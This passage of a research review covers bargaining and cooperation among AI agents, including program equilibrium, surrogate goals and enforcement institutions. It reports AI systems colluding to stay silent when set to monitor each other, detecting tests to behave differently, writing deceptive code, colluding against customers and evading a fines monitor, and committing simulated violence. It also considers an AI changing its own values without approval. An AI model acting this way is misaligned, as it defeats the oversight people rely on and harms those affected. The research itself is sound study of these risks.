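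Competition between programs might favour the better equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. In the main version of the experiment, every population they tried ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. However, each program either always cooperated or always defected against a given opponent, so none could cooperate only 60% of the time. The experiment is evidence that programs can escape mutual defection, but it does not show how they would divide a gain when each prefers a different split.

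Giving the programs less information might also rule out some bad equilibria. Oesterheld has studied programs that learn only how similar they are to their opponent. He told Filan that only good equilibria remain in some of these games.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

So far, the players have known everything about the game except each other's choice of program, but capable bargainers can also fail to agree because they have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to such cases by letting a program reveal private information only if the other program meets certain conditions. The paper proves a folk theorem for these games, giving conditions under which the parties can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

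In the earlier example, B's uncertainty about A's strength wasted nearly 7 units on average. With conditional disclosure, A's program could first read B's program and release proof of A's strength only if B's program would respond with an offer worth accepting.

The condition matters most when revealing the secret would destroy its value, as with a flaw that A has found in B's software. A's program would release the information only if B's program could use it only to calculate an offer until the deal was final. Two people would struggle to give each other this guarantee because neither can stop the other from remembering what they heard.

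Programs could handle secret price limits in the same way. In the earlier example, the seller with a $40 limit and the buyer with a $60 limit failed to trade. Their programs could agree to reveal both limits at once and trade at the midpoint of $50, so each side would gain $10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would not apply, because it assumes that neither side can prove its limit to the other.

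However, an agent can only prove what it knows. If the buyer tells their agent that the limit is $50, the agent's code and instructions will show a limit of $50, and the buyer's real limit will stay secret. Conditional disclosure is therefore most useful for facts that somebody can check independently, such as the existence of a software flaw, or for the AI system's own goals.

Programs could also keep some promises that people would break. In the example where A was about to become stronger, A's program could commit to a 60–40 split for all ten months. But this would reassure B only if the program still controlled A's share of the cluster after the first month. If A's owner could replace the program, B would still have a reason to fight immediately.

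Disclosure would not settle which split is fair, or stop two parties from making incompatible commitments before they read each other's code. The parties also need a way to check that the disclosed information is true.

### Obstacles to mutual inspection

In the theory, each program receives the other's full code, and the computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. Real AI agents fail to meet these conditions in several ways.

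Most of an agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers instead of readable instructions. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. Without a proof, FairBot would defect, however cooperative the network was. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that this gives other parties a reason to make themselves easier to understand, and applies the same idea to companies that can read each other's bylaws. But a developer can respond to this incentive only if it knows how to build a capable system that others can read.

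The ε program does not have this problem, because it only has to run its opponent, not understand it. But the simulation has to look real to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent that can be tested only on certain inputs can behave differently on all the rest. Current models sometimes detect tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it recognised the vending machine simulation. An agent that could tell when its opponent was simulating it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

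Being able to read a program's code helps only if that program makes the decision. Suppose A shows B a FairBot but can secretly run a program that always defects. B's program responds only to the code it is shown, so it cooperates either way, and A gets 3 instead of 2 by cheating. B can cheat in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both sides can always change their program's behaviour without the other noticing, program equilibria without randomising produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

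A company that publishes its agent's code therefore also has to prove that the agent is running that code, and that nobody will replace it before the deal is complete. Clifton describes the theory as an idealised form of mutual auditing and suggests learning from real inspection schemes. One is the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members agreed to let each other monitor their military activities from the air. AI models are harder to inspect than military equipment because a copy of a model looks the same whether or not it is the one in use.

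Disclosure can also make a party easier to exploit. If the car owner let the buyer read her agent's instructions, the buyer would learn her lowest price. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. A counterpart with a full copy of an agent could practise against it thousands of times, looking for an argument or a hidden instruction that makes it concede. In the MIT competition, hidden instructions worked on some agents even though their opponents had no such copy.

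The parties may not need to show each other everything. When one side acts first, only that side needs to be readable. If A publishes a program that runs B's program and copies its move, B does best by submitting one that cooperates, and A doesn't need to predict B. Auctioneers do something similar when they announce the rule that will determine the winner. Two companies could also disclose their agents' prompts but keep the underlying models private. Oesterheld calls this a program game with partial information, since a prompt reveals only part of what an agent will do.

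### Tests with language models

A language model could also write a short program to act for it. The other side could then read the program, even if nobody could interpret the model. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand and write such programs.

The researchers first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names. It still got 84% right when they also replaced all variable and function names with meaningless text. The models were therefore following the logic of the code instead of just recognising well-known names. They did worse on strategies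 that involved chance.

In a second experiment, agents running Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, wrote programs that played two games against each other. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players moved around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour reduced the opponent's score by two points. After each match, the agents could read the program their opponent had just used and write a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their own score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive their opponents where it helped.

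The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only ones to write misleading code with any regularity. They took some points from the cooperative agents but did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how the mix of agents would change if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

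The programs read their opponents' code mostly in the first match. After that, the agents adapted mainly by studying the previous match and rewriting their programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple programs that reward cooperation and punish defection over the ten rounds.

These results show that language models can read strategic code and react to it sensibly. They are much weaker evidence about program equilibrium, because players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without reading any code. A more direct test would have agents submit programs for a single round, so that they couldn't retaliate in a later match. Newer models would probably write better programs, but they might also be better at hiding traps in them.

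### When people do not want the programs to cooperate

Duclaux and colleagues studied mutual inspection partly because it could help AI systems collude. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another's work, or have two systems argue so that a person can judge between them. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they cooperate with each other, both stay silent and the person learns nothing.

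Duclaux and colleagues tested how much their eight programs needed to know about each other by giving them only partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When the programs required 80% confidence, cooperation appeared suddenly as the information improved. With 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity removed, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required only 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, or 7% if the information came from the text of the code instead of its behaviour.

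The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Nobody has yet shown that neural networks have a similar threshold. But two copies of the same model have a great deal of information about each other from the start, without exchanging code. A developer who wants one AI system to report another's misconduct may therefore do better to pair different models and prevent each from identifying the model it is checking.

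## Making failed bargaining less costly

Even programs that can read each other's code may lock in incompatible demands before reading it. Some researchers therefore try to limit the damage when bargaining fails. This is hard because a party with less to lose from failure also has less reason to compromise. The proposals try to spare the principals the harm of conflict while their agents keep bargaining as if that harm would still occur.

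### Drawing threats to a harmless target

Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes her money and Bob loses customers. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use a similar threat in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* to explain surrogate goals, which are harmless goals added to draw threats away from what a party really values. Bob could make his agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and works equally well on the agent.

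If the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales and his agent refuses 30% of such threats, refusals cost him an average of $300 per threat, assuming the rival always carries out her threats. With the surrogate goal, refusals cost him nothing. The agent still gives up the market in the other 70% of cases, so Bob needs another way to prevent those losses.

Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He imagines an agent that wants above all to survive and adds the goal of preventing the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres do not occur naturally, so the new goal does not distract the agent from its other goals. The goal could also take effect only when somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers to trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

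Baumann argues that the agent should respond to the new threats as it would have responded to the old ones. If it gave in less often, threateners would be worse off and might punish the agent by attacking what it originally valued. If it gave in more often, extortion would be more rewarding and the agent would face more of it.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond in this way. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it says it will burn its own money instead. They measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat, then added the surrogate goal and measured how often it gave in to the threat to burn money.

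Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training, on surrogate threats paired with suitable responses worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate requests. In the first, the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it responded to the rewritten scenario. This last request did not mention surrogate goals, so the model could not dismiss the threat as harmless.

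An agent with this goal might also protect banknotes when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues checked for this in 1,216 other scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current models. The researchers also had to adjust their instructions because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones. Most importantly, the scenarios fixed which threat the target faced, so the experiments show that a model can treat two threats alike but do not test whether a threatener would choose the harmless one.

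### Improvements that need no forecast

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how delegates bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off however the bargaining goes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the broader concept. The paper considers principals who trust their delegates to bargain well but cannot predict what they will do.

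Let G be the game the delegates play under their ordinary instructions and G′ the game they play under changed ones. Π(G) is the outcome they reach in G, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is principal *i*'s real payoff. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every principal *i*,

*u*<sub>i</sub>(Π(G′)) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(Π(G)) with certainty.

An agreement can raise both principals' average payoffs and still be unsafe, because it can leave one of them worse off in some cases. In the earlier game where A and B could each lock in a demand for 80 units, agreeing on a 50–50 split in advance would raise both averages from 32 to 50. But a principal whose delegate would have won 80 units would get 30 fewer, so a principal who expected to win would refuse the agreement.

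Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of two countries disputing a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war. The governments can instead tell their commissions not to send armies, but to treat two competing claims as being as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other government gives the same one, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

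The argument that this is safe rests on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, so removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. If both hold, the commissions would make competing claims in exactly the cases where they would otherwise have gone to war.

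The same method works for A and B. Suppose their principals arrange that, if both delegates lock in, the two sides will leave 40 units of computing time idle and take 30 each instead of fighting. They also tell the delegates to keep treating a clash as worth 0. Each delegate still locks in 60% of the time.

| What the delegates do | Probability | A's payoff before | A's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
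| Both lock in | 0.36 | 0 | 30 |
| Only A locks in | 0.24 | 80 | 80 |
| Only B locks in | 0.24 | 20 | 20 |
| Both hold back | 0.16 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | | **32** | **42.8** |

B's averages are the same. The gain is 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 units, but the principals do not need to know the 0.36. If the delegates clash with probability *c*, each principal gains 30*c* on average, which is never negative.

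The instruction to treat a clash as worth 0 is essential. If the delegates valued it at 30, each would do better by locking in, no matter what the other did. It would get 30 instead of 20 if the other also locked in, and 80 instead of 50 if the other didn't. They would therefore always clash, and each principal would get 30, which is less than the original 32.

The simulated conflict that Clifton suggested for the cluster can serve the same purpose if the delegates bargain as usual and use it only if they fail to agree. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to people who set rules for others, such as someone comparing two market designs.

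### Programs that renegotiate

Principals who can estimate the odds might still reject a safe improvement if they thought it would weaken their bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players with such estimates, who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player wants the highest average payoff, given its beliefs about the other's program.

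One proposed solution adds a second step to whatever program a player would have submitted. The new program works out what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both sides name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each acts as its original program would have.

Suppose, for example, that two assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal gets 3 points from their own favourite slot and 1 point from either the other's favourite or a third slot. They get nothing if the assistants pick different slots. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, the second step can move both to the third slot, so each principal gets 1 point instead of 0.

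DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a player can add a renegotiation step without expecting to lose by it, provided the player is sure that others will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. This holds whatever else the player believes, even if it thinks the other side will probably give in.

### Payments and outside buyers

Surrogate goals require an agent that cares about something its principal does not. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this requirement with token games. Each side chooses a token, which is a label with no effect of its own. The parties commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of tokens, and these commitments can include payments.

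In one version, the principals sell a contract to an outside buyer. Suppose A's and B's principals can turn computing time into money. They commit to sharing the cluster peacefully if the tokens clash, but giving the value of all 100 units to whoever holds the contract. A clash still leaves each principal with 0, so neither has a new reason to bargain harder. A buyer who expects a clash 36% of the time would pay up to 36 for the contract. If the principals sell it for 36 and split the money, each receives 18 however the bargaining goes, which raises their averages from 32 to 50.

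The principals do not need a forecast, but the buyer does and may lose money. The buyer must also be unable to influence the bargaining. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price until after the bargaining, so it does not affect what each side believes about the other.

To find out how often safe improvements exist, they generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. Changing the delegates' instructions in the way Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed could produce a safe improvement in 6% of the games. Token games could do so in 9% without payments between the players and in 46% with them, though in most of that 46% only one player could gain. Real disputes do not have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often any of them would help.

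### Tougher demands

Even if delegates are instructed to treat a clash as worth 0, a principal can still choose a tougher delegate. Suppose A's principal sends a delegate that always locks in after both principals have accepted the 30-unit arrangement, while B's delegate still locks in 60% of the time. A's principal now gets 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50 units on average instead of 42.8. B's principal gets 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, less than the 32 they would get with no arrangement.

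In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni proposes that each party join the arrangement only if its participation does not change the other's demands. If A had made its delegate tougher because of the arrangement, B's principal would then refuse to join.

This condition may be too weak. A might demand 60% of the resource from everyone because it expects most opponents to join, even though it would demand only 50% from an opponent it knew would not. A treats participants and non-participants alike, but the prospect of less harmful conflict has still raised its demands. Some researchers therefore want a party's demand to match what it would have demanded had it known that its opponent would not join. DiGiovanni regards the choice between the two conditions as an open question.

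The order in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal and sets its demands may also matter. If it adopts the goal first, it has reason to care about the threats its demands may provoke. If its makers fix the demands first, they may ask for more because they know that a clash will do them little harm.

### Proving the change

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes in it. If Bob's rival thinks his agent is pretending to care about burned money, she will threaten the advertisements instead. Baumann points out that Bob is then no worse off than before, since his agent still responds to threats against the business. But once the agent has the new goal, it has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of it can use it for extortion. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it or building it into an AI system from the start. A threatener might check that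 the goal is real by running a faithful simulation of the agent.

Renegotiation requires more proof because B has to know what A would have demanded if B had refused to take part, and A's actual behaviour does not reveal this. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might make proof easier if the principal leaves all the bargaining to the agent, because others could then check the goal alone. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards. In a token game, for example, the parties can see whether each took the promised action or made the promised payment.

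### Which improvement?

A and B could also agree that a clash would give A 60 units and B 40, or the reverse. Both arrangements are safe improvements on getting nothing, but each side prefers a different one. If they cannot agree on one, they still face the original conflict. Torges warned of a similar problem in choosing a standard of fairness.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule picks one from the overlap. A program's set can depend on the other program. They prove that, under further assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by including enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum as it would otherwise. Each player's minimum is the least that player gets in any outcome on the Pareto frontier.

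For A and B this is 20 units each, the amount a side gets when it gives in to the other's demand. A clash would therefore leave neither side worse off than conceding, and with the original lock-in rates each would average at least 39.2 units. The players can still fail to agree on anything better than the minimum. DiGiovanni has since written that the published procedure needs reworking because it offers the minimum unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

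In the random games, how often the players disagreed about which improvement to choose depended heavily on the method. With changed instructions, both players favoured the same improvement in 6.2% of all games and different ones in 0.2%. With token games and payments, they agreed in 4.9% and disagreed in 8.4%. Payments create more opportunities to improve on conflict, but they also make the players more likely to prefer different improvements.

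### Threateners who refuse the surrogate

If Bob's agent cares equally about the advertisements and the burned money, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. She may also prefer one threat for reasons Bob doesn't know. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines cases where only the threatener knows how much carrying out each threat would hurt her reputation. Suppose that burning money and running the advertisements would each cost the rival $100. She will prefer to burn money if the advertisements would also do $20 of damage to her reputation, but she will prefer the advertisements if they would instead bring her $20 in new business.

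Bob could make his agent care slightly more about the burned money, which would outweigh small differences of this kind. But this would give every threatener a slightly more effective threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead making the agent less willing to give in to threats against the business. A rival who did not know about or understand the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals and might run the advertisements more often.

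A threatener could also threaten the original goal and the surrogate at once to increase the pressure. Baumann proposes a surrogate that allows for larger threats. For example, the agent could object more strongly to larger platinum spheres, so that someone who wanted to make a bigger threat could threaten to create a bigger sphere. The problem becomes harder with many agents. If each member of a family adopts a different surrogate goal, threatening one member's life may still be the most efficient way to put pressure on all of them.

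### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent it. A developer might forbid a system from changing its own values without human approval, a natural precaution against misalignment. If a conflict then killed or cut off the people who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any of these people, and thinks it would add very little risk. But the system itself would have to judge whether the new goal was harmless and whether its overseers were out of reach.

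## Contracts, mediators and shared records

With the methods described so far, the parties have to enforce their agreements themselves. People usually have outside help, such as courts that can enforce a contract or escrow services that can hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Several studies in 2026 tested whether similar institutions work for AI agents that have no reason to trust each other.

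### Making cooperation pay

Suppose a court fines anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma an amount *f*. With the same payoffs as before:

- If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *f* by defecting.
- If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − *f* by defecting.

Any fine larger than 1 outweighs what A gains by defecting, so cooperation becomes A's best choice whatever B does. The same holds for B, and when both cooperate, neither pays the fine. If the court catches only half of all defections, the fine has to be larger than 2, because a defector pays only half of it on average.

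The players can write a similar penalty into a contract, so that a defector pays the other player rather than a court. Any payment larger than 1 also works, but somebody still has to make the defector pay.

A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for players A and B if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting directly and 0 by cooperating directly. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best reply. A therefore never loses by delegating, and the mediator does not have to punish anyone.

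Players can also cooperate without a third party if they expect to meet again. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. B cooperates until A defects, and then defects for good. A gets 10 on average by always cooperating. By always defecting, A gets 3 in the first round and about 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 7. Reputation can sustain cooperation in the same way between players who meet only once, provided each can see how the other treated earlier partners.

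Whoever runs the place where agents meet can also remove the option to defect. For example, a marketplace could release the goods and the payment only at the same time.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They proved that rational players can use any of these mechanisms to sustain an outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, though repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which outcome real agents will reach.

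Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every other model. For mediators and contracts, the players first proposed terms and voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

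| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, showing also the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Mediators did slightly worse than contracts at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Once users had switched away from such models, the difference disappeared.

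Reputation did badly because the models did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, and they defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. A few defectors can therefore spread defection through a whole market, because each player that retaliates also gets a bad record.

Contracts secured cooperation, but players still had to bargain over the terms and did not always share the gain evenly. On the table's scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have gained if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Payments between players make such uneven splits possible, and Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous.

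A more realistic market produced a different ranking. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents running on the DeepSeek-V3 model bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until these made up almost half the market.

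The study ran the market once without any institution and once with each of seven institutions. An honest agent gained 1,209 points on average without any institution, 1,556 with a mediator and 1,130 with contracts. Delegating to the mediator was free and took a single step. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed only 2,717 trades in the contract market, compared with 12,563 without any institution. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty for a breach was twice the value of a traded unit.

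Punishment did worst. One version of the market had a court, but victims seldom used it because they had to pay a fee to complain and risked a fine if the court rejected the complaint. Honest agents gained 852 points in that version. In another, any agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from a cheat, but most agents left this to others, and honest agents gained only 685.

Each market was run only once, which is weak evidence for small differences. In a later test, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheating programs with language models told to sabotage the market, and the first version of this attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%. They attribute the rise to extra trade, but it could also be chance. The 7% gap between contracts and no institution could be chance too, while the mediator's 29% lead is harder to attribute to chance. The market without institutions did fairly well because its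 agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them.

### Fining a cartel

Institutions can also break up agreements that harm outsiders. In the pricing game described earlier, agents colluded against their customers as soon as they could. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fines would prevent this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They could collude without exchanging messages if each firm took over one product and left the other to its rival.

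As in the prisoner's dilemma, a fine deters collusion only if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $200 per round and the authorities catch it one time in four, the penalty has to be at least $800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. Severe collusion occurred by the end of half of the runs with no rules and 44% of the runs in which the agents' prompts banned collusion. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

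Under the third regime, a conventional program checked each round's public figures for signs that the firms were dividing the market. A first offence brought a warning, and further offences brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit. A persistent offender could also lose access to the market for several rounds. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits against their fines. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, and the average level of collusion fell for every model and pair of models.

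The program often had to act, issuing 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs. It checked for some of the same patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion, so an agent that learned to avoid these patterns could look competitive while colluding in some other way. The paper lists this as a limitation.

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain why they would rely on fines instead of instructions. Because training may leave a model with unintended goals, they propose treating an agent's goals as unknown and arranging monitoring, rewards and penalties so that the agent gains more by obeying the rules than by breaking them. This works only on agents that care about what the institution can take away.

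### Blocking an offence or punishing it afterwards

Experiments with simulated towns let researchers compare prevention and punishment directly. The first, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), put ten agents in each of five copies of a town for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools, including tools for theft, violence and arson. The rules prohibited these acts, but breaking them had no consequences unless the agents voted for some.

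The five towns differed only in their models. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence and arson spread, and all ten agents died within four days. All ten GPT-5-mini agents also died, with little violence and without voting. The Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, but their offences kept increasing. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived and committed no violence, theft or arson. The fifth town mixed all four models, and three of its agents survived. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. An agent's behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues published figures from only one run per town, although they say that repeated runs ended in broadly the same way.

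For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a smaller version of the town and added enforcement. They ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each, always with ten agents on a newer Grok model. They chose Grok as the hardest case. Agents could commit four offences: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

In some runs, software checked every action before it took effect and rejected all four kinds of offence. The agents attempted 341 offences in 18 such runs and completed none. This follows from the design, since an agent cannot hit anyone if the software ignores the command. Even so, one of the first three towns with this protection lost most of its agents when they ran out of energy.

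In other runs, offences took effect, but victims and witnesses could report them and have the offender punished. At first they had to walk to the police station, and few did. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of offences. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared two standards of proof. Reports led to a penalty 42% of the time with witnesses alone and 92% of the time with a digitally signed record of every action. Agents committed 154 offences across five runs with witnesses and 118 with the signed record.

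Punishment did not stop the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86% of these offences and received 54 of the 57 penalties. When a penalised agent offended again, it typically did so one simulated hour later. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and its reasoning treated reports as more conflict, not as a drawback. Offenders also took revenge, committing 32 offences against agents that had reported them.

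The penalties were too small to deter even an agent that cared about them. An agent gained 80 points of influence in the town from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Since agents reported only a third of offences, an offender could expect to lose about 69 points even if every report succeeded. A penalty of about 240 points would have cancelled the gain. The study therefore shows that weak penalties fail against an agent whose instructions call for conflict, but it gives little evidence on whether stronger penalties would deter other agents. The other nine agents committed 28 offences with witness proof and 11 with the signed record. However, their prompts also told them how likely proof was, and that information alone may explain the difference.

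The fines in the Cournot market succeeded under better conditions. The monitoring program did not depend on victims to complain, the fines could take a whole round's profit, and the agents were pursuing profit. Where software can recognise a forbidden action in advance, blocking it is more reliable than fining it because blocking works whatever the agent's goals are. Collusion in the Cournot market would have been hard to block this way because each production decision was legal on its own and the collusion was visible only in the pattern over many rounds.

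### When the enforcer cheats

All of these institutions relied on an honest operator. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation run the town. As host, it blocked offences, kept the only log and judged complaints. While it was honest, no offences occurred in five runs.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents' offences through, deleted them from the log and regularly filed false reports against agents of the other two organisations. In five runs, the host let through 71 offences, all by Anchor. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its own false reports, each of which got an innocent agent punished.

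The alternative was a shared record with no central host. Each organisation kept its own copy of every signed action, and an action took effect only if the software of both other organisations accepted it. The host's organisation tried the same tricks in five more runs. No offence took effect, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop making useless complaints or to retaliate. Nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. Companies that use such a platform therefore cannot count on their agents to notice that its operator is cheating.

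Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system for writing its rules. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. This limits how far they could select favourable results, but they still chose what to test. The agents had no way to attack the protocol itself, and only one organisation cheated, while applying the rules fairly to everyone else. The study did not test a dishonest organisation that blocks its rivals' legitimate actions, which could happen when each action needs every other organisation's approval.

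### Who would write the rules?

Even a perfect record of actions is of little use to a court that cannot find out whom an agent works for. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, list the shared systems that a world full of agents would need. They compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driver training cannot. Their proposals include:

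- **Identity:** a link between each agent and a legally responsible person or company, much like a car's number plate, which the public need not be able to see.
- **Certification:** checked statements about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has.
- **Commitment devices:** ways to enforce what agents promise each other.
- **Incident reports and rollbacks:** ways to report harm and to undo an agent's actions.

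Reputation also depends on identity, since a cheater could otherwise start again under a new name. But an identity system is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first company to adopt one gains little. Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks, by contrast, help even a company that adopts them alone.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes keeping agents' markets partly separate from the human economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would spread less easily. The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time and must set limits beforehand. However, no single company or government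 controls how separate the two economies are. If one company restricts its agents and others do not, it loses business, and the other companies' agents still link the two economies.

The agents could write rules themselves. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Ng and Shen, agents proposed and voted on how the mediator should act. Claude agents in Emergence World added 32 articles to their town's constitution, and 98% of their votes were in favour. But agents vote only on behalf of those they represent. Sellers' agents could unanimously adopt a binding minimum price, and the customers who paid it would have no vote. Tewolde and colleagues warn that tools for cooperation can enable collusion in this way.

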